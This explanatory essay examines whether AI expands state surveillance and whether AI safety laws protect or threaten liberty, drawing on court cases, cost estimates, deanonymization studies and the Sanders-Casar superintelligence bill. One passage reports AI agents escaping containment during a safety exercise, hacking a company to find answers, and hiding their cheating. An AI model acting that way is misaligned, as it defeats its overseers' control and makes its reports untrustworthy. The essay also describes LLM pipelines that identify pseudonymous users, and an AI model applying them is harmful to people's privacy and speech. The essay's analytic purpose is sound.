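# AI, surveillance and civil liberties: whether safeguards against dangerous AI protect freedom or threaten it

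## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence affects civil liberties in two ways. Governments and companies can use it to watch people, because software can now read, sort and compare records that once required human analysts. AI may also cause severe harm, for example by helping someone engineer a disease or by escaping its makers' control, and some of the proposed remedies also involve watching people. A safeguard here means any rule, technical limit or monitoring scheme meant to stop AI from causing severe harm. The two questions are whether surveillance grows as AI becomes more capable, and whether safeguards against dangerous AI leave people more or less free than they would be without them.

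The two questions can have different answers. Surveillance could grow whether or not a country has safeguards against dangerous AI. US agencies buy location records from commercial brokers, and they can run AI on those records with or without a law restraining dangerous AI. Even strict safeguards may leave surveillance untouched, since a rule about how companies train AI does not limit how the police use cameras. A single safeguard can also both protect freedom and threaten it. Suppose an AI company scans its users' requests for attempts to make a pathogen. The scanning lowers the chance of an attack, and with it the chance that a frightened government takes emergency powers. It may also leave the company holding a record of what millions of people asked in private, which the police may later want for unrelated cases. Using the record that way would be purpose drift, which means using a power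 or dataset for ends other than those that originally justified it.

### Surveillance and the liberties it touches

Surveillance has three stages: collecting information about people, analysing it, and acting on the result. All three occurred in the US Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Google was already logging the positions of its users' phones about every two minutes through Location History, a service that more than 500 million people had switched on. The police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. They narrowed the list, looked at two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and had Google name three users. Prosecutors charged one of them, Okello Chatrie. The claim that AI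 transforms surveillance is largely about analysis, the stage that used to require the most staff.

Surveillance capacity is what a government or company could observe and analyse with its tools, data and staff, whether or not it does so. Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data on a whole population, rather than on people already under suspicion. Arguments about AI and freedom often confuse capacity with use, but evidence that a model could read every message in a country does not show that any agency is using it to do so. Capacity can still matter before anyone uses it. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan replied, writing for the Supreme Court, that officials could pick those two hours out of a record of all a person's movements, and that this access gave them "a virtual panopticon", a reference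 to a prison design in which one unseen guard can watch any inmate.

Civil liberties protect the individual against power. The ones at stake here are privacy, speech, association, due process and freedom from arbitrary search, and surveillance harms each in a different way. It invades privacy through inference as much as through exposure. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, Scott (2026) says analysts can use commercial records to deduce the religion, politics, medical conditions and gun ownership of people suspected of nothing. People also speak less freely when they expect an audience they did not choose. For that reason, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes government use of AI to sort social media posts by viewpoint. Surveillance can also reveal whom people associate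 with. CBS News reported that a panel advising the US intelligence agencies found that data anyone can buy is enough to identify people who attend protests or take part in certain religious activities.

Due process depends on a person knowing about the evidence and being able to contest it. Resch writes in *Surveillance for Sale* that when agencies buy data, the people in the dataset get no notice and no chance to object, and defence lawyers and courts often never learn of the purchase. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects freedom from arbitrary search. It forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows a warrant only on probable cause, for a particular place and particular persons or things (text reprinted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). A geofence search reverses that order by starting with everyone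 who was near a place and looking for a suspect among them.

All of these harms can fall on people who have done nothing wrong. The police in Virginia obtained the names and movements of two phone users besides Chatrie. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) points out that a geofence can also include witnesses, passers-by and people in a different building. Someone who stays home from a rally for fear of being put on a list has lost some freedom of association, even if no official ever looks at the list.

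### Compute, training and open-weight models

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. It is often measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Training means having a model learn from very large amounts of data, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that regulators find chips attractive to regulate because a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them, and because officials can count and withhold physical objects more easily than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy.

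An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a company that carefully monitors a dangerous ability in its own model provides protection for months, perhaps a year, before people can run something similar at home unmonitored.

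### Safeguards sorted by whom they watch

The effect of a safeguard on liberty depends a great deal on who comes under observation. Four groups are possible, each with a plain example:

1. Chip makers and data centres. An international registry could record who holds each high-end AI chip. Sastry and colleagues discuss such a registry as one option, though they differ among themselves on which options they would want.
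2. AI developers. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on the makers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
3. Users of AI. A company can screen what people type into its chatbot and close the accounts of those who seek help with a weapon.
4. Everyone. A state could make all its residents carry a recording device and have software check the recordings for signs that someone is building a weapon, whether or not they ever use AI.

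This sorting depends on who is watched, and that is not always the party with the legal duty. For example, "know your customer" checks would require cloud companies to establish who is renting their chips. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that such checks would place almost no privacy burden on consumers if they covered only direct buyers of very large amounts of compute. Those buyers are mostly AI developers. Extending the checks to anyone who rents a single chip for an afternoon would turn a safeguard that watches companies into one that watches users, with almost no change to the rule's wording.

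Measures further down the list involve watching far more people, but they are not always more dangerous to liberty. Heim and colleagues favour governing compute but call it "a double-edged sword", because control over large amounts of compute is an economic and political resource that officials or companies could abuse without reading anyone's messages. The limits of one group of measures can also push governments towards the next. Screening users works only while a company runs the model. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, a government that wants the same protection has to stop developers from publishing, watch the hardware or watch everybody.

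Verification means the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping to an agreement on AI, as when a state wants proof that a rival has not started a forbidden training run. Zero data retention is a provider's commitment not to store what users type or what the model answers. It reduces the records that a government could demand, but also those the provider can review when it suspects misuse.

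### The third-party doctrine and data for sale

Companies hold most of the records in question, so it matters a lot how easily governments can get them. In the United States, the starting point is the third-party doctrine, under which data handed to a company has little or no constitutional protection from government search, with exceptions. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases about 1970s technology. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

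The exceptions have grown since. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of records showing which phone masts a handset had used. *Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, went further. It held that obtaining even two hours of phone location data counts as a search, and that users do not give up their protection by switching on an optional service. The government had stressed that only about a third of Google's account holders used Location History. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some opting in. Five justices joined that opinion, and a sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result on other grounds. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had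 no expectation of privacy, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The justices in *Chatrie* left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, and they did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. Laperruque and Ringrose read the opinion as a two-part test: how sensitive the data is, and whether the customer shared it because they wanted the company to see and use it or merely because the service works that way. On that reading, a conversation with a chatbot should have a fair claim to protection, but no court has yet ruled that it is protected. Laperruque and Ringrose list several matters as still open, including searches for everyone who typed a certain prompt into an AI system, number-plate readers, and face recognition at protests.

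The larger gap concerns purchases. A 1986 federal statute forbids phone and internet companies to sell sensitive customer data to government agencies, but it does not mention data brokers, which barely existed then. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, explains that companies can therefore sell the data to a broker, who can sell it to the government. Much of the data brokers sell comes from ordinary phone apps. Resch describes two channels. Brokers pay app developers to embed code that passes on a phone's location. Apps that auction advertising space can also broadcast the phone's coordinates to many bidders, who can keep the data even if they lose.

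The buyers include the FBI, the Department of Defense and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (Joffe-Block, 2026). At a Senate hearing in March 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, declined to promise that the bureau would stop buying Americans' location data. Location records usually carry no name, but a device that spends every night at one address and every working day at another is not hard to link to a person. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could assemble purchased records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon says that a private company cannot dictate how the government lawfully uses its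 technology. But Anthropic's position is less strict than its refusal suggests. Scott cites press reports that the company accepted the use of its tools on foreign-intelligence intercepts, which also contain Americans' communications.

No court appears to have squarely decided whether the government may legally buy the data. Senator Tom Cotton gave the simplest defence, reported by TechSpot, that the data is commercially available, so the government may buy what others can. *End-Running Warrants*, a note in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, offers a more careful defence. It accepts that people reasonably expect privacy in their location records, but argues that an open-market purchase is not "state action" in the constitutional sense, so the Fourth Amendment does not apply. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, disputes the assumption that the amendment can never apply to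 a purchase, and Laperruque and Ringrose think it makes little sense, after *Chatrie*, for protection to disappear because the government paid. *Chatrie* badly weakens the claim that brokered location data is not private, but it does not refute the state-action argument, which never depended on the data being public.

A test case may be slow to arrive, since agencies keep their purchases secret and few people can show that a purchase affected them. Congress could act faster, but it had enacted none of the proposed bans by 12 June 2026. Reformers had hoped to attach them to a surveillance law that lapsed that day. The intelligence agencies published their first report on their data purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, notes that this has widened the gap in transparency between them and the rest of the government, and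 wants Congress to require the same openness of federal law enforcement.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data no matter who holds it, so EU law has no third-party doctrine. An authority that obtains such data needs a legal basis and must limit itself to what is necessary and proportionate. On those grounds, the EU's Court of Justice has rejected blanket retention of phone and internet records to fight crime, though it allows exceptions, notably for serious threats to national security.

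### What "net positive" requires

A safeguard is net positive for liberty if it leaves people freer than they would probably be without it. The world without the safeguard is not ideal, since it already contains data brokers, geofence warrants and agencies with AI contracts. It may also contain disasters that the safeguard would have prevented, along with whatever powers governments would take afterwards. Showing that a chip registry carries some risk of abuse is therefore not enough to show that it leaves people less free.

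Defenders of a safeguard have to apply the same realism to it, rather than assume that every limit in the draft will be respected. They have to allow for purpose drift, for leaks, and for weakness in the oversight bodies (the courts, boards, inspectors or agencies responsible for checking those who hold surveillance or regulatory powers). Sastry and colleagues observe that subtle design details could determine whether a compute policy does good or harm on balance. A verdict on safeguards in general is therefore unlikely to be worth much, and it is more useful to compare particular schemes with particular alternatives.

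There are four competing views on those comparisons. One is that AI lets a state watch a whole population without a large and willing staff. Another is that safeguards against dangerous AI would themselves create the means of state control, because they concentrate power over a general-purpose technology among officials and a few companies. Defenders of safeguards reply that well-designed limits protect liberty, since an AI catastrophe, or a seizure of power with AI's help, would take away far more freedom than the limits do. The most radical view is that surviving dangerous technology requires surveillance of everyone, and that this is acceptable if the watched can also observe the watchers, an arrangement called reciprocal transparency.

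## The case that AI removes the labour limit on surveillance

States already hold, or can buy, far more information about people than their employees could read. This shortage of readers has been one of the main practical limits on what governments learn. AI can do much of the reading, so surveillance could grow a great deal even if no legislature grants new powers to collect data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this case in March 2026 in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, writing that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal but have been impractical.

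Patel overstates the legal part of the argument by treating the third-party doctrine as if it had no exceptions, although *Carpenter* had already made one. The argument is strongest for data that agencies already have or can buy, where the courts have not yet settled the limits.

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier uses the example of a private detective to distinguish collecting data from understanding it. A detective hired for surveillance reports where you went, whom you met and what you bought. A detective hired to spy on you bugs your house and reports what you said. Phones, bank cards and apps now produce the surveillance report automatically for almost everyone. Recording conversations became easy too, but somebody still had to listen to them and work out what mattered. Language models can summarise an hour of talk in a page, or sort millions of conversations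 by topic. An analyst could ask who discussed a certain subject last month, or who passed on whose instructions. If the recordings still exist, the analyst can choose the target long after the conversation.

Surveillance by humans also requires enough people willing to carry it out. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal view in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, notes that East Germany's secret police relied on one percent of the population as informants, on top of its full-time staff. AI agents loyal to whoever controls them would not leak information or disobey illegal orders. Even a well-behaved model might not recognise an illegal order. Barak imagines an automated tax agency in which each AI agent audits one person, unaware that the agency's leaders chose all the targets because of the targets' politics.

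Models can refuse to help, and Barak points out that a company's safeguards need not be perfect to stop mass surveillance. Patel expects that protection not to last long, because by 2028 a government could use an open-weight model good enough to take notes on a camera feed.

### What it used to cost to follow someone

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what US federal agents would spend to track one suspect by various methods. They put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour, including benefits. Following someone unnoticed takes about five agents, so that one of them has a clear path whichever way the target turns. A GPS tracker needs only four agent-hours to fit and remove, plus a subscription of about $40 a month, so it costs $240 whether it runs for a day or for four weeks.

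| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $250 |
| One car with two agents | $105 | $105 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

Following a suspect with five cars for 28 days cost $184,800, or 770 times as much as using the GPS device. The essay was a response to *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car and monitoring it was a search. Justice Alito wrote in *Jones* that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani wanted courts to replace the practical protection with a legal one whenever a new technique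 cut the cost of tracking to a tenth or less, though they admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

Their figures leave out the cost of reviewing the data. This omission hardly matters for one suspect, but reviewing is most of the work of tracking a whole population. Putting a tracker on every car in 2014 would have produced more coordinates than any agency had time to study. AI could now remove much of the labour of interpreting that data, as GPS removed the labour of following people.

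### The price of watching every camera

Patel's best-known example is an estimate of what it would cost to process footage from American security cameras with AI. It assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the small units in which models process text and images), and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. Each camera then generates 100 tokens a second. Together they generate 10 billion, which cost $1,000 to process. That comes to about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

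That is about $315 per camera per year, or 3.6 cents an hour. An agent who watched twenty screens at once would cost $2.50 per screen-hour at Bankston and Soltani's rate, roughly seventy times as much. But the agent would see more, because someone walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds and could cross a camera's view between frames. Sampling every second would raise the bill to $315 billion. The estimate covers only the model's input, so the notes it writes would cost extra.

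The number of cameras is plausible. CBS News reported that the research firm IHS Markit counted 70 million in 2018, which would lower the bill to $22 billion. Access is a bigger problem. Shops and other commercial sites have the most cameras, according to Security Sales' *U.S. Security Camera Penetration Rate Rivals China's, Report Says* (2019), so a government would have to buy, request or compel access to millions of separate systems. Cameras are therefore a poor example of surveillance for which a government needs no new power to collect data.

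Text is a better example, and much cheaper to process. A thousand tokens covers one of Patel's frames or about 750 English words. If each of 340 million Americans wrote or received 10,000 words a day, a model could process all of it for about $165 million a year at Patel's price.

The storage needed depends on what the government keeps. If a frame is 100 kilobytes, a year of frames from every camera would take up about 32 billion gigabytes. Keeping only a 300-byte note on each frame would require 0.3% of that, but nobody could then check a note against its picture.

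Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would cut the bill to about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year among the most cost-efficient models. The rate varied widely. On a test of hard science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

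Describing a street scene probably takes modest ability, so the slower rates may be the better guide, though none of these tests measured how well a model watches video. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked token prices by market tier and found that those of the cheapest models halve about every 1.1 years. Applied to Patel's starting figure, the different rates soon diverge:

| Yearly fall in price | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
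|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (Patel) | $31.5bn | $3.2bn | $315m | $3m |
| Fivefold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end of main range) | $31.5bn | $6.3bn | $1.3bn | $50m |
| Halving every 1.1 years (Du, cheapest models) | $31.5bn | $16.8bn | $8.9bn | $2.5bn |
| 1.7-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores) | $31.5bn | $18.6bn | $10.9bn | $3.8bn |

Prices need not fall smoothly. In spring 2026, The Decoder reported that renting one of Nvidia's newest chips cost $4.08 an hour, up 48% in two months. Token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions over the year (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*), so neither is a reliable guide to the other. Even so, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of a given level of capability falls fast.

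Patel's conclusion does not depend much on which rate is right. Even at the slowest rate, analysing the feeds from every camera in the country would cost less than $4 billion by 2030, which a large state could afford. A government could also start with 1% of the cameras, for $315 million at the 2026 price. Legal and practical access to the feeds is a much stronger constraint than the cost of analysing them.

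### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

People often speak freely online because they use pseudonyms. A patient investigator could sometimes work out who they were, but few people were worth the effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this work. One co-author works at Anthropic.

Researchers gathered a test group of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who each one was. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. In nearly all the other cases it declined to answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

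The same method worked less well on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on 33 of them, and it named 11. They had to check the names by hand and judged nine correct, but could not be certain.

To find out what the language models contributed, the researchers also built a system with four steps:

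1. A model extracts telling details from a person's posts, such as their job, city and interests.
2. The system turns each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar people have similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates.
3. One model picks the likeliest candidate, and a stronger model compares the two profiles in detail.
4. A confidence score determines whether the system gives a name or abstains.

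They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the matching accounts. Without the reasoning in the third step, it found 4.4%. An older technique, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from the step that replaces an investigator's judgement.

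People who post more are much easier to identify. In a test using film discussions on Reddit, the researchers split each user's posts into two profiles and had the system match them up again. When 90% of its answers were right, the system matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The researchers accept that their success rates may be lower for the general public, since people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are probably not trying hard to hide.

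Later work suggests that the ability is spreading. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people and asked 15 model set-ups to identify the subjects. The best five succeeded 47% to 48% of the time, and two of those used open-weight models. Some open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the subjects without web search, using only what they had learned in training. The subjects had all disclosed a good deal about themselves online, so these figures are not estimates for the whole population. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked data to a real person during harmless tasks without being asked.

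### Errors across a whole population

Most of these tests gave the system an easier problem than a government would face, because every person it looked for was somewhere in the database. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens otherwise:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Suppose a system correctly names 50% of the people who are in its database, wrongly names 5% of them, and gives a name for 1% of the people who are not in it. If everyone searched for is in the database, the system's precision (the share of its answers that are right) is 91%. If one person in 100 is in the database, about a third of the answers are right, and if one in 10,000 is, one answer in 200 is right.

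An investigator can demand more confidence and accept fewer answers. Lermen and colleagues report that one version of their system could still find about 9% of matches, with 90% of its answers right, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. To be that accurate, the system would have to wrongly name no more than about one in a million people without a match. The test included only 5,000 such people, too few to confirm a rate that low. Even if the system had wrongly named none of them, its true error rate could still be six in 10,000, and at that rate nearly all the names it gave would be wrong. The researchers warn that estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

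These errors limit surveillance but do not necessarily protect people from it. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, it named a specific, unrelated person 81.6% of the time. Such errors would hamper police who need evidence reliable enough for court. They matter much less to a government that wants to frighten its critics, since people who fear a false accusation may also keep quiet.

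False details in the data protect people from identification only partly. When Wen and Li replaced true details in interviews with plausible false ones, the models' average success rate fell from 75% to 34%. The sample included only interviews on which at least one model had originally succeeded. Several models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. The same tendency could lead a model to dismiss evidence that it has identified the wrong person.

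### Acting on what the software finds

AI reduces the labour needed to analyse surveillance data, but people still have to follow up the results. In a hypothetical country of 300 million with 3,000 people planning serious violence, software that detected 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 1,000 would produce about 303,000 suspects, of whom only 2,970 would be planning violence. No police force could investigate them all properly. More AI could narrow the list, as the reasoning step did for Lermen and colleagues, but people would still have to question suspects, and courts would still have to hear cases.

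This objection is strongest for crimes that require an arrest and a trial, and weaker for penalties that an office can impose by letter. Barak's imaginary tax agency could open thousands of politically motivated audits without any new hardware, because the state already has the power to enforce them. A state could cancel permits or benefits in much the same way.

### Encryption and other defences

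Encryption prevents automated analysis of the content of many conversations, because a model cannot summarise a message it cannot decrypt. It does less to hide who contacted whom and when, which is often enough to map a group of friends or activists. It also does not protect public posts, which were the main data Lermen and colleagues used.

AI can improve some of the defences. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model on records of earlier attacks to find the phrases that gave people away. Removing those phrases cut the attackers' average success rate on the same sample to 35%, compared with 62% when ordinary software masked names and places. The strongest attackers still identified more than half of the subjects.

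In his Windows on Theory post, Barak is fairly hopeful that AI can expand oversight as well as surveillance, and that developers can build cryptographic protections into it. Patel doubts that oversight and surveillance will balance, because AI amplifies whatever power people already have, and the state starts with a monopoly on force. The evidence on redaction fits Patel's view a little better. An attacker needs to find only one revealing combination of details, so a person has to remove them all, including from posts that other people may already have copied.

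### Whether AI would weaken authoritarian states

Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rule partly by threatening people, but they cannot frighten or imprison an AI agent. They also depend on loyalty to a party or nation, which software can only simulate. Agents can cross borders and copy themselves, and foreign attackers can turn them against the government. If AI also makes many workers redundant, the regime will have more discontented citizens to manage with tools it does not fully control.

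Barak fears an AI bureaucracy that carries out every order, while Veitch expects one that no ruler can discipline. Veitch's argument is mostly theoretical, and it applies far more to autonomous agents than to the simple systems in Patel's estimate. Software that writes a note about a camera frame has little opportunity to disobey, and officials can replace it if it works badly. A regime could use such tools for years while keeping autonomous agents away from anything important. If AI did make rulers less secure, they might respond by watching their citizens more closely.

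## The case that safeguards build the means of state control

Once software can carry out surveillance, law has to provide most of the restraint on governments. A law against dangerous AI would usually give officials new powers over the companies that make the software, and some critics oppose such laws for that reason. Many of these critics accept that AI could be dangerous, but they fear that a state able to decide which models may exist, and who may run them, would have more power over its citizens than any network of cameras could give it.

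### Terms that a hostile government could stretch

Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI safety laws would rest on vague phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk", which a would-be despot could interpret to mean almost anything. Officials could call a model manipulative because it tells users that the administration's tariffs are a mistake. They could treat a model that refuses to help with mass surveillance as a threat to national security. They could also declare a model trained to refuse unconstitutional orders an autonomy risk, because it acts on its own sense of right and wrong. The government would then be using safety law to punish behaviour that protects people from it.

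Patel's main evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which concerned autonomous weapons as well as mass surveillance. The Pentagon threatened the company with two laws that had nothing to do with AI. One was a 2018 power to exclude "supply chain risks", meant to keep components from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military hardware. The other was the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. By March 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Patel thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have stopped buying from Anthropic, since no army wants a supplier that can cut it off, but he objects to the attempt to destroy the company's business. He also calls Anthropic naive for supporting regulation, because he thinks a purpose-built AI regulator would give the same officials a more effective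 way to coerce AI companies.

The episode can also support the opposite conclusion. The Pentagon coerced an AI company without any AI safety law, so the absence of such a law did not protect the company. Patel concedes that regulation could solve a real problem, because precautions are expensive and a company that takes them alone falls behind its rivals. But old statutes leave the target with a defence. A company can argue in court that Congress wrote the 2018 power for suspect foreign parts, not for a contract dispute with an American firm. It would have much less to argue if Congress had told a regulator to prevent "autonomy risk" and let the regulator define the term. Vague terms would therefore add to the powers a government already has, and how much depends on the drafting.

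### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill now before Congress makes it possible to test the argument on actual drafting. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. An Associated Press report, carried as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. It has four main parts:

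1. A permanent ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports two definitions: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
2. A ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.
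3. An immediate pause on work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is about a month's work for 10,000 H100 chips, if each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules.
4. A licensing system after the pause. Companies would need a charter from the department, would have to submit plans before developing a system, and would need approval before releasing it.

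Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The phrase usually means forced dissolution.

Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the precursor clause would outlaw AI that already exists. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of six traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If they are right, their bill would make the leading companies' current models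 illegal.

Other traits look even broader. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. If the bill doesn't define deception more narrowly than that, it would cover a poker program that bluffs.

Schlangen objects mostly to the law's breadth and Patel to its vagueness, but both flaws give officials much the same discretion. When every leading company is breaking the law, officials choose whom to prosecute, and a company that has annoyed the government has cause to worry. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The ban on possession could also reach ordinary people. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait might be committing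 an offence, and the police could enforce that rule only by finding out what people keep on their own computers.

The bill covers some of Patel's examples better than others. Officials could punish a model for criticising tariffs without showing that the criticism was false, because the relevant trait is a capacity to deceive, which almost any fluent model has. But none of the traits that the press has described covers a model that refuses to help with surveillance. The sponsors' summary came closer to what Patel fears. In it, Sanders and Casar counted as superintelligent any system able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". An official could easily accuse a critical or disobedient model of "undermining" the government. By Stan's account, the definition in the introduced text refers to humanity but not the government, so redrafting may already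 have removed one of the most dangerous words.

The licensing system may deserve more attention than the criminal ban. Prosecutors would have to persuade a jury to convict someone, but officials could keep a model off the market just by delaying its approval, without giving their real reason. The pause has a similar weakness because it depends on the department being fully staffed, and the administration controls how fast the department hires.

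The sponsors have a reasonable case for acting on dangerous abilities before they do harm. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, then tried to hide their cheating. It therefore makes sense for a law to address hacking and deception. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and that no other industry gets to set its own rules based on its own tolerance for risk.

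The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, but he objects to this proposal. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the announcement, calls the permanent ban too broad and naive about the difficulty of measuring what AI can do. Marcus warns that it would leave authoritarians room to "play games with the rules". He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, which would let companies build more capable systems once they had shown a competent independent authority, with high assurance, that they had "sufficient alignment, control, and oversight". However, "sufficient" is about as open to interpretation as the terms on Patel's list, so the wording protects liberty only if the authority is independent.

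The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is the part of the bill officials would find hardest to abuse, because nobody can read a political opinion into a number. The bill would use that threshold to stop work, which goes further than the EU's AI Act. But the amount of computation that went into a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. To catch dangerous systems more reliably, lawmakers have to let someone judge what a system can do, which brings back some of the discretion Patel fears. They can limit that discretion by tying penalties to published tests and letting companies appeal to a court.

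### Access to AI as a liberty

Licensing could restrict freedom even if every official applied it honestly. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, starts from the scenario's expectation that nearly everything important will run through AI. People would use models to get business advice, engineer products and plan election campaigns. If so, a government that decides which models may exist also influences what its citizens can find out and work through, even if it never reads their conversations. England controlled printing in a similar way until 1695, when Parliament let the licensing law lapse. Licensers approved books before publication, so they could control what people read without watching any readers.

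Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, when proposals to license the most capable models were new. He argued that if only a few approved organisations had full access to powerful models, while everyone else used restricted products, those organisations would gain enormous power over the rest of society. He saw this as a retreat from the Enlightenment's belief in spreading knowledge, and wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of who may develop it. The United States never adopted the licensing he opposed, and capable open-weight models have continued to appear, so his prediction remains untested.

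The comparison with printing is weaker than it looks, because the English licensers judged opinions, while a safety regulator could judge only abilities, such as whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. Drug regulators similarly decide which medicines doctors may prescribe without deciding what doctors may believe. The objection is much stronger when approval depends on a model's values or its political answers. Patel thinks it is very dangerous for governments to dictate AI's values. He likes Dario Amodei's idea that companies should train their models on different written constitutions and let users choose among them. A regulator that tested only for specific dangerous abilities would still allow users that choice.

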